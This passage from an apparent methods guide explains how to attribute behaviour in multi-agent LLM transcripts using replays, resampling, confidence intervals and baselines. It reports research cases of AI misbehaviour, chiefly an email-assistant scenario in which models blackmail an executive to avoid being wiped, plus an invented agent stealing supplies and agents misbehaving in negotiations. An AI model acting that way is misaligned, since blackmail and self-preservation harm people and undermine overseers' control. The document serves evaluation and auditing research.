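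An exact replay reproduces the recorded run token for token. A replay in distribution produces new messages with the same probabilities as before. If $p_m(y\mid h)$ is the original probability of message $y$, and $p_m^{\text{replay}}(y\mid h)$ its probability in the reconstruction, then the requirement is

$$p_m^{\text{replay}}(y\mid h)=p_m(y\mid h)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Claims about rates need only this weaker match. These include claims about propensity and susceptibility, and comparisons of two models or two histories. But each replay needs fresh random numbers, because five copies with the same ones, like those in the snapshot experiment, can amount to one observation repeated five times.

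Exact replay is necessary for claims about what would have happened in one particular run, such as "with the same luck, Kade would not have stolen if that message had been missing." Even with exact replay, the original and edited runs are hard to compare, because once they differ by a word, the same random numbers select among different options. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this problem to future work. Most investigators can settle for the claim that the message raised the probability of theft.

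Exact replay is also a strong test of whether the record is complete. If a model reproduces several hundred recorded tokens at temperature 1 with the recorded seed, little that affected those tokens can be missing from the record. A failure is harder to interpret on a hosted model, where differences in rounding alone could cause it.

Researchers should not join the end of a new run to the beginning of an old one just because the two share a seed. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error stopped one of 192 multi-agent runs partway. A rerun with matching seeds differed from the part already completed, so the researchers replaced the whole run.

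### Checking the reconstruction with control replays

The practical test of a reconstruction is to replay the unedited history many times and see whether the original behavior is among the results. If Kade steals in 30 of 100 control replays, the recorded theft was an ordinary outcome of the reconstructed situation. If Kade never steals in $n$ replays, the 95 percent upper limit on the theft rate is

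$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

or about 3 percent for 100 replays and 45 percent for five.

If no replay reproduces the theft, the theft may have been a rare event, or the reconstruction may lack whatever prompted it. Replaying ordinary turns can help to distinguish these explanations, because nobody selected those turns for being unusual. Suppose the investigator picks 20 ordinary turns by the same model, replays each one 19 times and measures the length of every message. If the reconstruction is accurate, each original has a one in ten chance of being the longest or shortest in its group of 20, so this should happen for about two of the 20 originals. Eight or more would occur by chance in less than one test in a thousand, and would suggest that something is missing, perhaps an instruction to be brief. The same test works for any other numerical feature. Passing it is some evidence that the reconstruction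 is accurate, but the missing piece may affect only theft.

Gonuguntla's experiment ran at temperature 0, yet control replays that branched off early departed from the recorded commands 95 percent of the time for one model and 53 percent for another. The recording would therefore have been a misleading baseline for edited replays. None of 359 control replays changed whether the agent solved its task, but this is weak evidence of stability because the agents solved at most 3 percent of the tasks to begin with.

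The control and edited replays should alternate over the same period. Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same verdict in all five runs within a day, but one or two verdicts differed the next day under the same model name. If all the control replays ran on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, a change like that could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

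## Branching from one point and resampling

Control replays check a reconstruction, and they also give a first measurement of how often the behavior occurs when the conversation continues from the same point. The procedure is the same whether or not the history contains an edit:

1. Choose the branch point and save the exact history before it.
2. Decide where each continuation ends. For Kade's theft, that might be ten actions later.
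3. Draw $n$ continuations with fresh random numbers, at the temperature of the original run.
4. Score every continuation without knowing its condition.
5. Report the number of continuations, the rate and an interval around it.

Lowering the temperature to get a steadier answer from fewer runs changes the rate being measured. If a theft depends on a token with a probability of 40 percent and another token is more likely, the theft never happens at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose and gives an example in which doing so triples the smallest achievable variance in the scores.

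The investigator should also choose $n$ in advance. Someone who tests for a difference after each fifth of the planned runs and stops at the first significant result will, when no difference exists, find one about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Writers were branching text this way before researchers used it for attribution. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described an interface that kept several GPT-3 continuations of the same passage and arranged them in a tree. The published tool, Loom, has a command in its code repository (*loom*, by socketteer) to generate any number of continuations from a chosen point. Such a tree shows what a model might do next, but following the interesting branches doesn't tell you how often the model takes them. Counting the branches from the interface's "adaptive" mode doesn't either, because that mode samples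 distinct tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, so an unlikely token can get its own branch beside a very likely one. Estimating a rate requires random draws, or branches weighted by their probabilities.

### How many continuations are enough

If none of 20 continuations contains a theft, the 95 percent upper limit on the theft rate is still about 14 percent by the earlier formula. The investigator could therefore have missed a behavior that occurs once in eight runs.

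The textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, fails badly here. At 0 of 20 it has no width at all, which implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that this interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time at $n=100$, instead of the promised 95. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

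$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Six thefts in 20 continuations give an interval from 15 to 52 percent. Thirty in 100 give 22 to 40 percent.

A comparison needs an interval for the difference, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. If Kade steals in 30 of 100 control replays and 15 of 100 edited ones, the Wilson intervals are 22 to 40 percent and 9 to 23 percent, which overlap slightly. For two rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ with Wilson limits $(l_1,u_1)$ and $(l_2,u_2)$, a standard interval for the difference $d=\hat p_1-\hat p_2$ runs from

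$$d-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

Here that is 3 to 26 points, so the edit probably did reduce theft, though perhaps not by much.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference that would matter. The usual target is 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. With equal groups and a two-sided 5 percent test, the formula in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, becomes

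$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates.

| True rates | Continuations per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

The Cambridge research unit MRC CBU's table, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, uses a slightly different formula and gives 40 and 201 for the first two rows. Scoring errors increase the required sample size. With the scorer from the earlier example ($a=0.9$, $b=0.1$), true rates of 20 and 50 percent are measured as 26 and 50 percent, which raises the requirement from 39 to 64 per group. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does such power calculations and corrects for multiple comparisons.

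### Finding the turn where the behavior entered

The rate of a behavior among continuations resampled from one branch point shows how likely the behavior was by then. To find where it became likely, the investigator can branch after every turn and plot the rates. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this token by token within a single model's text. In a shared transcript, the natural unit is the turn. All participants respond again after the branch point, so the investigator needs a snapshot of the environment at each branch point.

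Let $r_t$ be the rate when the first $t$ turns stay as recorded. Here are invented rates for an episode like Kade's:

| Last turn kept as recorded | Theft rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | |
| 1. Gemini says food is short | 6% | +1 |
| 2. Grok says the storeroom is unguarded | 30% | +24 |
| 3. Kade offers to go and look | 34% | +4 |
| 4. Kade writes a plan to take supplies | 88% | +54 |
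| 5. Kade steals | 100% | +12 |

The rate before a turn is the average of the rates that could follow it:

$$r_{t-1}=\mathbb{E}\,[r_t],$$

where the average covers everything the participant might have written at turn $t$. Each change therefore compares the recorded turn with a typical alternative from the same participant. Grok's remark made theft much more likely than whatever Grok usually says at that point. Kade's plan made a larger difference, and Kade usually wrote something else there.

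The theft rate had to reach 100 percent by the end because the transcript was chosen for containing a theft. The changes therefore add up to $1-r_0$, or 95 points here, and only their distribution among the turns is informative. A turn can also matter even if its change is small. If Gemini says in almost every run that food is short, redrawing turn 1 produces nearly the same message, so the change stays near zero even if the shortage is the whole reason for the theft. Testing this requires removing the message, an edit covered in a later section.

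With 20 continuations per point, a rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 14. In a 66-turn conversation where no turn affected the rate, testing each change at the 5 percent level would still flag about three turns. Researchers should therefore use the scan to pick candidate turns, then test each candidate with new continuations sampled from just before and just after it.

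In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a jagged curve is noise by resampling two small open models answering multiple-choice questions. On one question, the curve was smooth apart from a few sharp jumps with 1,000 continuations per branch point, but with 20 it was hard to tell jumps from noise. The noise shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. Pooling neighboring points between detected jumps made 30 continuations per point about as accurate as 100 without pooling, but for the largest jumps pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

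Skipping positions saves money but can hide a jump. When Bigelow and colleagues widened the spacing from 4 tokens to 16, the share of probability misplaced near jumps rose from 7 to 16 percent. Wider spacing made little further difference because the method had already effectively missed the jump. A wide first scan is reasonable for a long transcript if the investigator then fills in the turns between any two points that differ, but it will still miss a rate that rises and falls back between two sampled points.

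Resampling only the last turn can be a useful first step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) did this with simulated doctors, resampling the final diagnosis ten times for each of 200 runs per model. The earlier conversation mostly settled the outcome, but for weaker models the diagnosis was still close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs. If Kade steals in nearly every resample of the last turn, the explanation lies earlier in the conversation, but if Kade steals in half of them, chance at that turn is a large part of the explanation.

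### An early turn also redraws the later ones

A harmless early turn can seem as important as the decisive one, as in Mahale's example, because resampling from the early turn also resamples the decisive one. Suppose a failure depends only on turn 2, and the model fails in 40 percent of resamples from that turn. Resampling from turn 1 also gives a 40 percent failure rate, so both turns appear to have an effect of 60 percentage points.

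*Causal Agent Replay* handles this with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is turn 2, because redrawing turn 3 no longer prevents the failure. Comparing failure rates at neighboring points gives the same answer, since the rate is 40 percent before and after turn 1 and jumps to 100 percent after turn 2.

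The two methods can disagree when several turns matter. In the table for Kade, the largest change is at turn 4, but 12 percent of redraws of turn 5 avoid the theft. With 20 continuations, an interval around that 12-point effect will usually include zero, so the rule will attribute the theft to turn 4. With 200, it will attribute the theft to turn 5. It is hard to defend a result that depends on the number of continuations, and using the full curve avoids this problem.

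Neither method divides responsibility properly when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose a failure requires mistakes at both steps, each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time, and both went wrong in the recorded run. Redrawing from step 1 brings the failure rate down from 100 to 9 percent, and redrawing only step 2 brings it down to 30. These effects of 91 and 70 points add up to far more than the 91 points available. *Causal Agent Replay* also computes Shapley values, which average the effect of fixing each step as recorded over every order in which the steps could be fixed. For either step,

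$$\phi=\tfrac12\,[(0.30-0.09)+(1-0.30)]=0.455.$$

Its estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with a total of 0.909 against the correct 0.91. Like the test of the point-of-commitment rule, this one used a synthetic case with a planted cause. The results show that the calculations work when the cause is known, but not how accurate they are on real agents' runs.

Counting a single success as proof is a worse shortcut. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) holds a step responsible if any of three edited replacements turns failure into success. In three of its four test sets, a model predicted the outcomes of the replacements, which were never run. When outcomes vary between runs, this rule flags far too many steps. Canale and Soulis found that their control replays from random steps succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. At that rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 62 percent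 of the time without any correction.

### Resampling a model's own reasoning

The most detailed resampling studies examine one model's written reasoning, treating each sentence as a turn. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used ten mathematics problems that an open DeepSeek model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they chose one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences, and drew 100 continuations from each sentence.

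One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because a leading zero doesn't count, but the model began with the tempting answer, 20. Its chance of reaching the correct answer declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal. Interrupting the model to demand an immediate answer didn't reveal this jump, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation that sentence 13 started.

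Bogdan and colleagues also dealt with replacements that repeat the original. They kept only the continuations whose new sentence $T$ differed in meaning from the recorded sentence $S$, and compared final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T\not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Sentences that made or reconsidered a plan scored higher than those that did calculations. An investigator scanning a shared transcript might likewise expect the decisive turn to be a proposal made well before the act.

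Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the method to blackmail. In their scenario, an AI email assistant learns that the executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Many of those traces contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

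A model can restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

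This is good evidence that the declarations themselves had little effect, but weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails announcing the wipe remained in the history and could have had the same influence without any declaration. The method also selects continuations in which the idea never returned, and those may differ from the others in other ways. Macar and colleagues caution that a model's internal workings may not match its written reasoning.

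They then tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context, had effects clustered near zero. They also sampled many sentences from the model at the insertion point and selected those with the intended meaning. These had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of the resampled ones. For example, after the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this," it continued reasoning about a keycard.

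If a resampled sentence and a handwritten one affect the model differently, the difference must come from their wording, because the same sentence in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote it. A resampled sentence probably fits the surrounding argument better, and may also make a stronger point than a stock phrase. A weak result from a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the edit was clumsy. When replacing a turn in a group chat, it is safer to sample alternatives from the participant who wrote it and pick one that lacks the suspected feature.

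Some influences build gradually, without a jump. Macar and colleagues gave another model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied increasing amounts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers at each length. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually. A conversation can presumably drift in the same way, without any single turn causing the change.

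### Sharing everything before the edit

Conditions are easier to compare when they share as much history as possible. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to arrange this in a group of models. Seven copies of a DeepSeek model played Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles discuss whom to suspect and vote someone out each day. The study tested whether the wording of a player's speeches affects the other players when the content stays the same.

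Li and colleagues played 30 games and saved a checkpoint at the start of every day. They replayed each day many times, rewriting one player's speeches in simpler, richer, blunter or friendlier language. All model replies before that player's first rewritten speech came from a shared cache, so the control and the edited replays were identical up to that point. After it, all players generated new replies. Without the cache, random differences earlier in the day would have added noise to the comparison.

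Each control was run twice. With no rewriting, 14 to 16 percent of the other players' votes differed from the original game. With simpler language, about 16 percent differed, which would have looked like a considerable effect without the control runs. The largest contrast, 4.2 percentage points, was between simpler language and a neutral paraphrase, but no effect on votes remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

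The drawback of a cache is that every replay continues from the same single draw of the earlier discussion. Li and colleagues could average over 289 combinations of player and day, but an investigator with one cached opening would learn the edit's effect for that opening only.

### Many continuations of one history are still one history

Even two hundred continuations from the moment before Kade's theft contain no information about how the theft rate varies between moments, which a claim about Claude agents in mixed towns depends on. Miller's formula for test questions shows what the extra runs buy. If an investigator samples $H$ histories at random and draws $K$ continuations of each, the average rate has standard error

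$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)},$$

where $p$ is the true rate for one history. More continuations shrink only the second term. In Miller's example the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so the two parts are $1/12$ and $1/6$. Two hundred runs then give these results:

| Histories | Continuations of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
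| 1 | 200 | 29 points |
| 10 | 20 | 10 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4 points |

Treating all 200 runs as independent, a mistake called pseudoreplication, would give a standard error of about 4 points in every row. The earlier formula for effective sample size corrects for the correlation $\rho$ between continuations of the same history. Here $\rho$ is $1/3$, so 200 continuations of ten histories give about as much information as 27 independent ones.

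The mistake can make an effect that occurs after only one unusual history look general. Suppose an edit raises the theft rate from 10 to 90 percent after one history and leaves it at 10 percent after four others, with 40 continuations per history in each condition. Pooling the continuations gives 26 percent with the edit and 10 percent without it, a difference that comes entirely from the one history. If the continuations were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand tests.

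The remedy is to calculate one difference per history and analyze those differences. Li and colleagues used whole games as the unit. Their significance test randomly flips the sign of all the differences from a game together, since a treatment with no effect should be as likely to lower a result as to raise it. With five histories, the smallest two-sided p-value such a test can give is $2/2^5$, or about 0.06, no matter how many continuations the investigator draws. A result below 0.05 requires at least six histories, and a useful test needs many more. The usual formulas for clustered data are also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5 percent test gives false alarms 8 to 12 percent of the time.

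When there are many histories, a few continuations of each are usually enough. Macar and colleagues did this to study how a model screens job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, resampled only once from every sentence, and averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. One resample gives almost no information about a single sentence, but averaging over hundreds showed which kinds of remark affected the decision. For example, calling an applicant overqualified made rejection more likely.

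The histories must also be separate. Twenty branch points along Kade's 15 days share the same neighbors, memories and earlier quarrels, so they belong to a single cluster. Supporting a claim about mixed towns in general requires more towns.

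## Rerunning the model without the shared history

Resampling shows how often a model behaves in a certain way after the recorded history, but not whether it would have done so without the other participants. One way to test this is to give the model the same request in a fresh chat. But a fresh chat lacks far more than the other participants' messages, so if the behavior disappears, it is often premature to conclude that they were responsible.

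### Three baselines

Suppose a model refuses a harmless request in 60 percent of control replays of a long group chat. An investigator could compare that with any of three baselines, which here have invented rates:

| Baseline | What the model receives | Refusal rate | How the original refusal looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | Its instructions and the request | 5% | An effect of the group chat |
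| Self-written history | An equally long conversation in which it wrote every model turn | 55% | The model's own habit in long conversations |
| Same history | The recorded group chat | 60% | An ordinary reply for this model at this point |

Against a fresh chat, the refusal looks like something the group caused, but against a self-written history it looks like a trait of the model. Both comparisons are correct. This model refuses far more often in any long conversation, and the group adds only a little. If $h_0$ is the instructions and request alone, $h_{\text{own}}$ a self-written history and $h$ the shared one, then

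$$p(m,h)-p(m,h_0)=\underbrace{p(m,h_{\text{own}})-p(m,h_0)}_{\text{the model's own drift}}+\underbrace{p(m,h)-p(m,h_{\text{own}})}_{\text{what the shared history adds}}.$$

In the example, the 55 points split into 50 and 5. Someone who runs only the fresh chat measures just the 55-point total and will be tempted to attribute all of it to the other participants.

In a self-written history, something has to supply the other side of the conversation. The simplest choice is to write a script of user messages before running any model, because the script stays the same whatever the model replies. Copies of the model could fill the other slots instead (self-play), but the copies influence one another. The investigator needs many self-written histories, each of which counts as one cluster.

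Fresh replies to the same history are control replays. They can't separate the model's effect from the history's, since the model and the history both stay the same, but they can help check whether the named model wrote a particular message.

### Asking every question in a fresh chat

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) compared fresh chats with chats that contained the model's own earlier answers. They interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about themselves, often casting the model as a psychotherapy client. The models described training as a harsh childhood and replacement as a constant threat. These stories may have developed because each model built on its own earlier answers.

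The experiment varied the setting (therapy or an autobiographical interview), the interviewer's warmth (high or neutral) and the history (full or reset), with 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations, or 200 in total. Each of the five model versions contributed 40 sessions. Every session used the same eleven questions and two unrelated tasks. In full-history sessions the conversation continued from one question to the next, while in reset sessions each question went into a new chat. Coders who did not know the condition marked each answer for eleven motifs, including shame, fear of replacement and a sense of worth that depends on being useful.

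Reset sessions kept 96.4 percent of the motifs found in full-history sessions. The average difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.41, but it varied between models. Full history clearly increased the motifs for Grok Fast, while the intervals for the other four versions included zero.

Although the totals were nearly equal, motifs per answer rose by 0.044 with each question in full-history sessions and fell by 0.037 in reset ones. Reset sessions must therefore have had slightly more motifs per answer early on and fewer later. An investigator who tested only the last few questions would have found a larger effect of history.

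Khadangi and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a stable, model-specific pattern. The reset supports the narrower conclusion that, on average, these models didn't need their earlier answers to produce the motifs. Every fresh chat still contained the role instructions, and the therapy setting raised the motif count by half a standard deviation. The questions also invited some of the motifs. The question that drew the most motifs was about how the model relates to people who evaluate or rely on it.

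A separate experiment in the same work varied the instructions. The models averaged 13.1 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire with a warm therapist and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. A behavior can therefore persist after a reset and still depend heavily on the instructions.

Two of the comparisons need care. First answers averaged 2.33 motifs in both conditions. The design guaranteed that match, apart from chance, because the first question always came with the same instructions and no earlier answers. Khadangi and colleagues count the result as evidence that the pattern was there before the conversation, but only the level of 2.33 is informative. On the last question, reset sessions kept only 75.2 percent of the motifs. That question asked the model to return to "the earlier conversation" and name its recurring themes, but a reset session had no earlier conversation. It helps to check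 that a request still makes sense in a fresh chat before running it there.

No other model took part in these interviews, so the 96.4 percent says nothing about what other models' messages would have done.

### When a model never does it alone

A common argument about groups of models is that if a model does something in a group but never alone, the other models caused it. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, argues this about seven models that planned a project in a group chat. Two AI judges checked each message for five traits. At least one trait appeared in 64.3 percent of group messages but in only 4.2 percent of messages from models working alone, where four of the five traits never appeared. El Kandoussi concludes that the behaviors emerge from interaction between agents.

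The definitions made much of this result inevitable. "Leading" meant assigning a task to another agent by name, and "agreeing" meant naming an agent and expressing agreement, so a model on its own could do neither. The drop in messages mentioning two or more specific technologies, from 39 percent to 4 percent, is better evidence that the group setting mattered, because a lone model could easily mention them. Something about that setting probably did have an effect. But working alone removed the whole setting at once, so the comparison can't show that the other models' words caused the drop.

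Even when a behavior is possible alone, the model may have had fewer chances to show it. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $q$ of its messages, independently, the probability of at least one case in $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each reply independently has a $q=1$ percent chance of showing a behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 percent in a single reply and 63 percent in a hundred. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) adjusts for length in a study of 16,800 AI agents in negotiations. Agents with a user present were 2.9 percentage points more likely to misbehave toward the other side, but their negotiations were also longer, and the adjustment reduced the gap to 2.0 points. Even the adjusted figure is hard to interpret, because the user's presence may have lengthened the negotiations. In a replay, the investigator can avoid this problem by fixing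 the number of messages in advance.

A conversation's topic can affect a model's behavior as much as the other participants do. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in three open models' internal activity to measure how far they moved from their usual assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where a reply fell along this direction, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model that writes strange things in a group chat about machine consciousness might be just as likely to write them to one person who raised the subject.

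Whether the baseline should cover the same topic as the original chat depends on the claim being tested. If the other models steered the chat toward consciousness, comparing it with a baseline that is also about consciousness misses that part of their influence.

The model's own drift is easy to overlook, because it takes place in the group chat too. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured it with groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. Each copy had a private brief about how to divide a budget. Some groups talked in pairs for 30 rounds. In others, each copy wrote privately, with the same number of model calls and no partner. A third set of groups received the briefs and did neither. Every copy took a ten-item personality test, unrelated to the budget, at the start and the end. The drift score adds up the absolute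 changes in five traits:

| Condition | Community grant | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Talking with copies | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Compared with the brief alone, talking increased drift by about 0.9 points on both budgets. Writing alone produced 75 and 78 percent of that increase. The remaining 0.23 and 0.20 points were not statistically significant, but with eight talking groups and five solo groups per budget, the experiment could easily have missed a real social effect. The paper's title attributes the drift to social interaction, but most of the increase also occurred when models wrote alone.

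Other text in the history can have similar effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various tasks. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated political positions after reading long texts, without interacting with another model. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. That change cannot all be attributed to the opponent, because GPT-5 also changed 13.5 percent of its political positions after only reading. The two figures come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the opponent's effect.

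Earlier replies can also carry errors forward. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for data-analysis code and later asked to switch to another method. The model wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of its history, but with that reply included, it carried over a setting from the old method and introduced a bug. Most of the paper's tests used replies recorded in the conversations, not ones written by the tested model, so replies a model didn't write can evidently cause this kind of error.

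Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. In *Drift No More?* (2025), the divergence between a tested model and a reference fluctuated around a limited level. Experimenters can check whether a behavior has leveled off by measuring it after histories of several lengths that the model wrote itself. If it has, the baseline doesn't have to be exactly as long as the group chat.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents that seemed unbiased in isolation could develop a collective bias through repeated interactions. The paper tested agents in isolation by using each agent's first interaction, before it had any memory, so the comparison changed both the agent's memory and its exposure to other agents. A closer baseline would be an agent with an equally long memory that no other agent had influenced.

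The most convincing comparison keeps the group, the topic and the number of messages the same and removes only the suspected influence. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, and the teams whose record contained only honest work served as this kind of control.

### A model that takes over another's conversation

The model behind a slot sometimes changes partway through a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied this because a reseller of AI access could answer a customer's first requests with the expensive model it advertises and then switch to a cheaper one. Later requests cost more because every call resends the whole history.

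Tian started from 200 real requests and continued each with user messages that a small model had written in advance. In a takeover, the advertised model wrote the first four of eight replies and a substitute wrote the rest. Tian then ran a classifier, trained to tell eleven models apart by their writing, on the fifth reply. The table gives the share of substitute replies that the classifier flagged as not coming from the advertised model, at a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms.

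| Substitute and advertised model | In the substitute's own conversation | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| MiniMax M3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 92% |

The substitute models had begun to write like the models they replaced. Across ten pairs of models, a takeover raised the classifier's log-odds for the advertised model by 6.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. Detection fell much less than that factor suggests because the classifier's scores were already extreme. Training the classifier on takeovers raised detection of DeepSeek in place of Sonnet from 72 to 83 percent, but did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was not in its training data.

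To find out what the substitutes were picking up, Tian kept the fifth request fixed and changed the four earlier replies:

- When another model restated the replies in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits (units of log-odds), depending on which model did the restating.
- When open-model substitutes received the replies rewritten in their own style, their shift shrank by 3.6.
- When a third model rewrote the replies in its style, the substitute's writing moved toward that third model by 2.0.

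The substitute's move toward the third model, which had only reworded the history, is the best evidence that the history influences the substitute through style. A restatement might reduce the shift because it loses content, and a model might treat text in its own style differently from other text, but neither possibility explains this move. Two human readers judged that 6 to 18 percent of the rewrites had lost important content. Under a stricter rule that excluded short rewrites, the move shrank to 1.1 logits.

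Copying explains little of the effect. Only 1.3 percent of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences also appeared in the history, and masking them left the shift unchanged. Formatting explains more, especially when the substitute came from the same company as the advertised model. In those cases, removing headings, bold type and similar markup eliminated 63 percent of the shift. Varying style and content separately would have made the case for style stronger, but Tian's attempt failed because the editing models could not reproduce the intended styles.

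The effect was still 6.2 logits six replies after the takeover. The size of the effect depended on which model took over. When Claude Sonnet continued an open model's conversation, it moved 4.0 logits toward that model's style, while GPT-6.1 Sol moved only 0.2. Open models moved 6.8 to 12.9 logits.

These results apply most directly when an operator replaces the model in a slot and keeps the history, so that the new model receives its predecessor's replies in the assistant role. In many group chats, other models' messages arrive as user text instead. This may make a model less likely to copy their style, but Tian's experiments don't establish whether this is so.

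### Genuine models that fail the test

A test can also produce false positives. Models have characteristic answers when asked to flip a coin or name a random digit, so an auditor can interrupt a conversation with such questions to check for a substitute. In Tian's experiments, these questions exposed every substitute, even after a takeover, but they also flagged models that nobody had replaced.

With a threshold based on fresh conversations, the random-number questions wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28 percent of long conversations, MiniMax in 53 percent and Gemma 27B in all of them. Gemma's "random" digit was 3 in 94 percent of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77 percent of cases after a long history. A standard test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution wrongly rejected all nine genuine models, each in 55 to 100 percent of repetitions.

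The models had written all the earlier replies themselves, so no other model could have caused the change. Someone who compared Gemma's digits in a group chat with those from a fresh chat might well have blamed the group.

Some behaviors are more reliable than others for identifying a model in a long conversation. A test using questions about facts such as melting points, with a threshold that allowed for the model's own inconsistency, flagged 3 percent of long conversations with the genuine models and 97 percent of those with substitutes. This version of the test covered only two open models.

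### Ranking a reply among fresh answers to the same history

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference answers the same history as the reply under test. It has four steps:

1. Send the exact history before the reply to the genuine model $n$ times, with the same settings and at about the same time.
2. Score the reply and the $n$ reference answers for how much they resemble the genuine model's writing.
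3. Compute the reply's rank among them.
4. Repeat this for several replies and combine the ranks.

If $B$ references score below the reply and $E$ tie with it, the rank is

$$u=\frac{B+V(E+1)}{n+1},$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With four references and no ties, a reply that scores lowest gets a $u$ between 0 and 0.2, one that scores second lowest gets a $u$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. The random number spreads the ranks evenly within each band. A small $u$ means that the reply resembles the genuine model less than that model's own fresh answers do.

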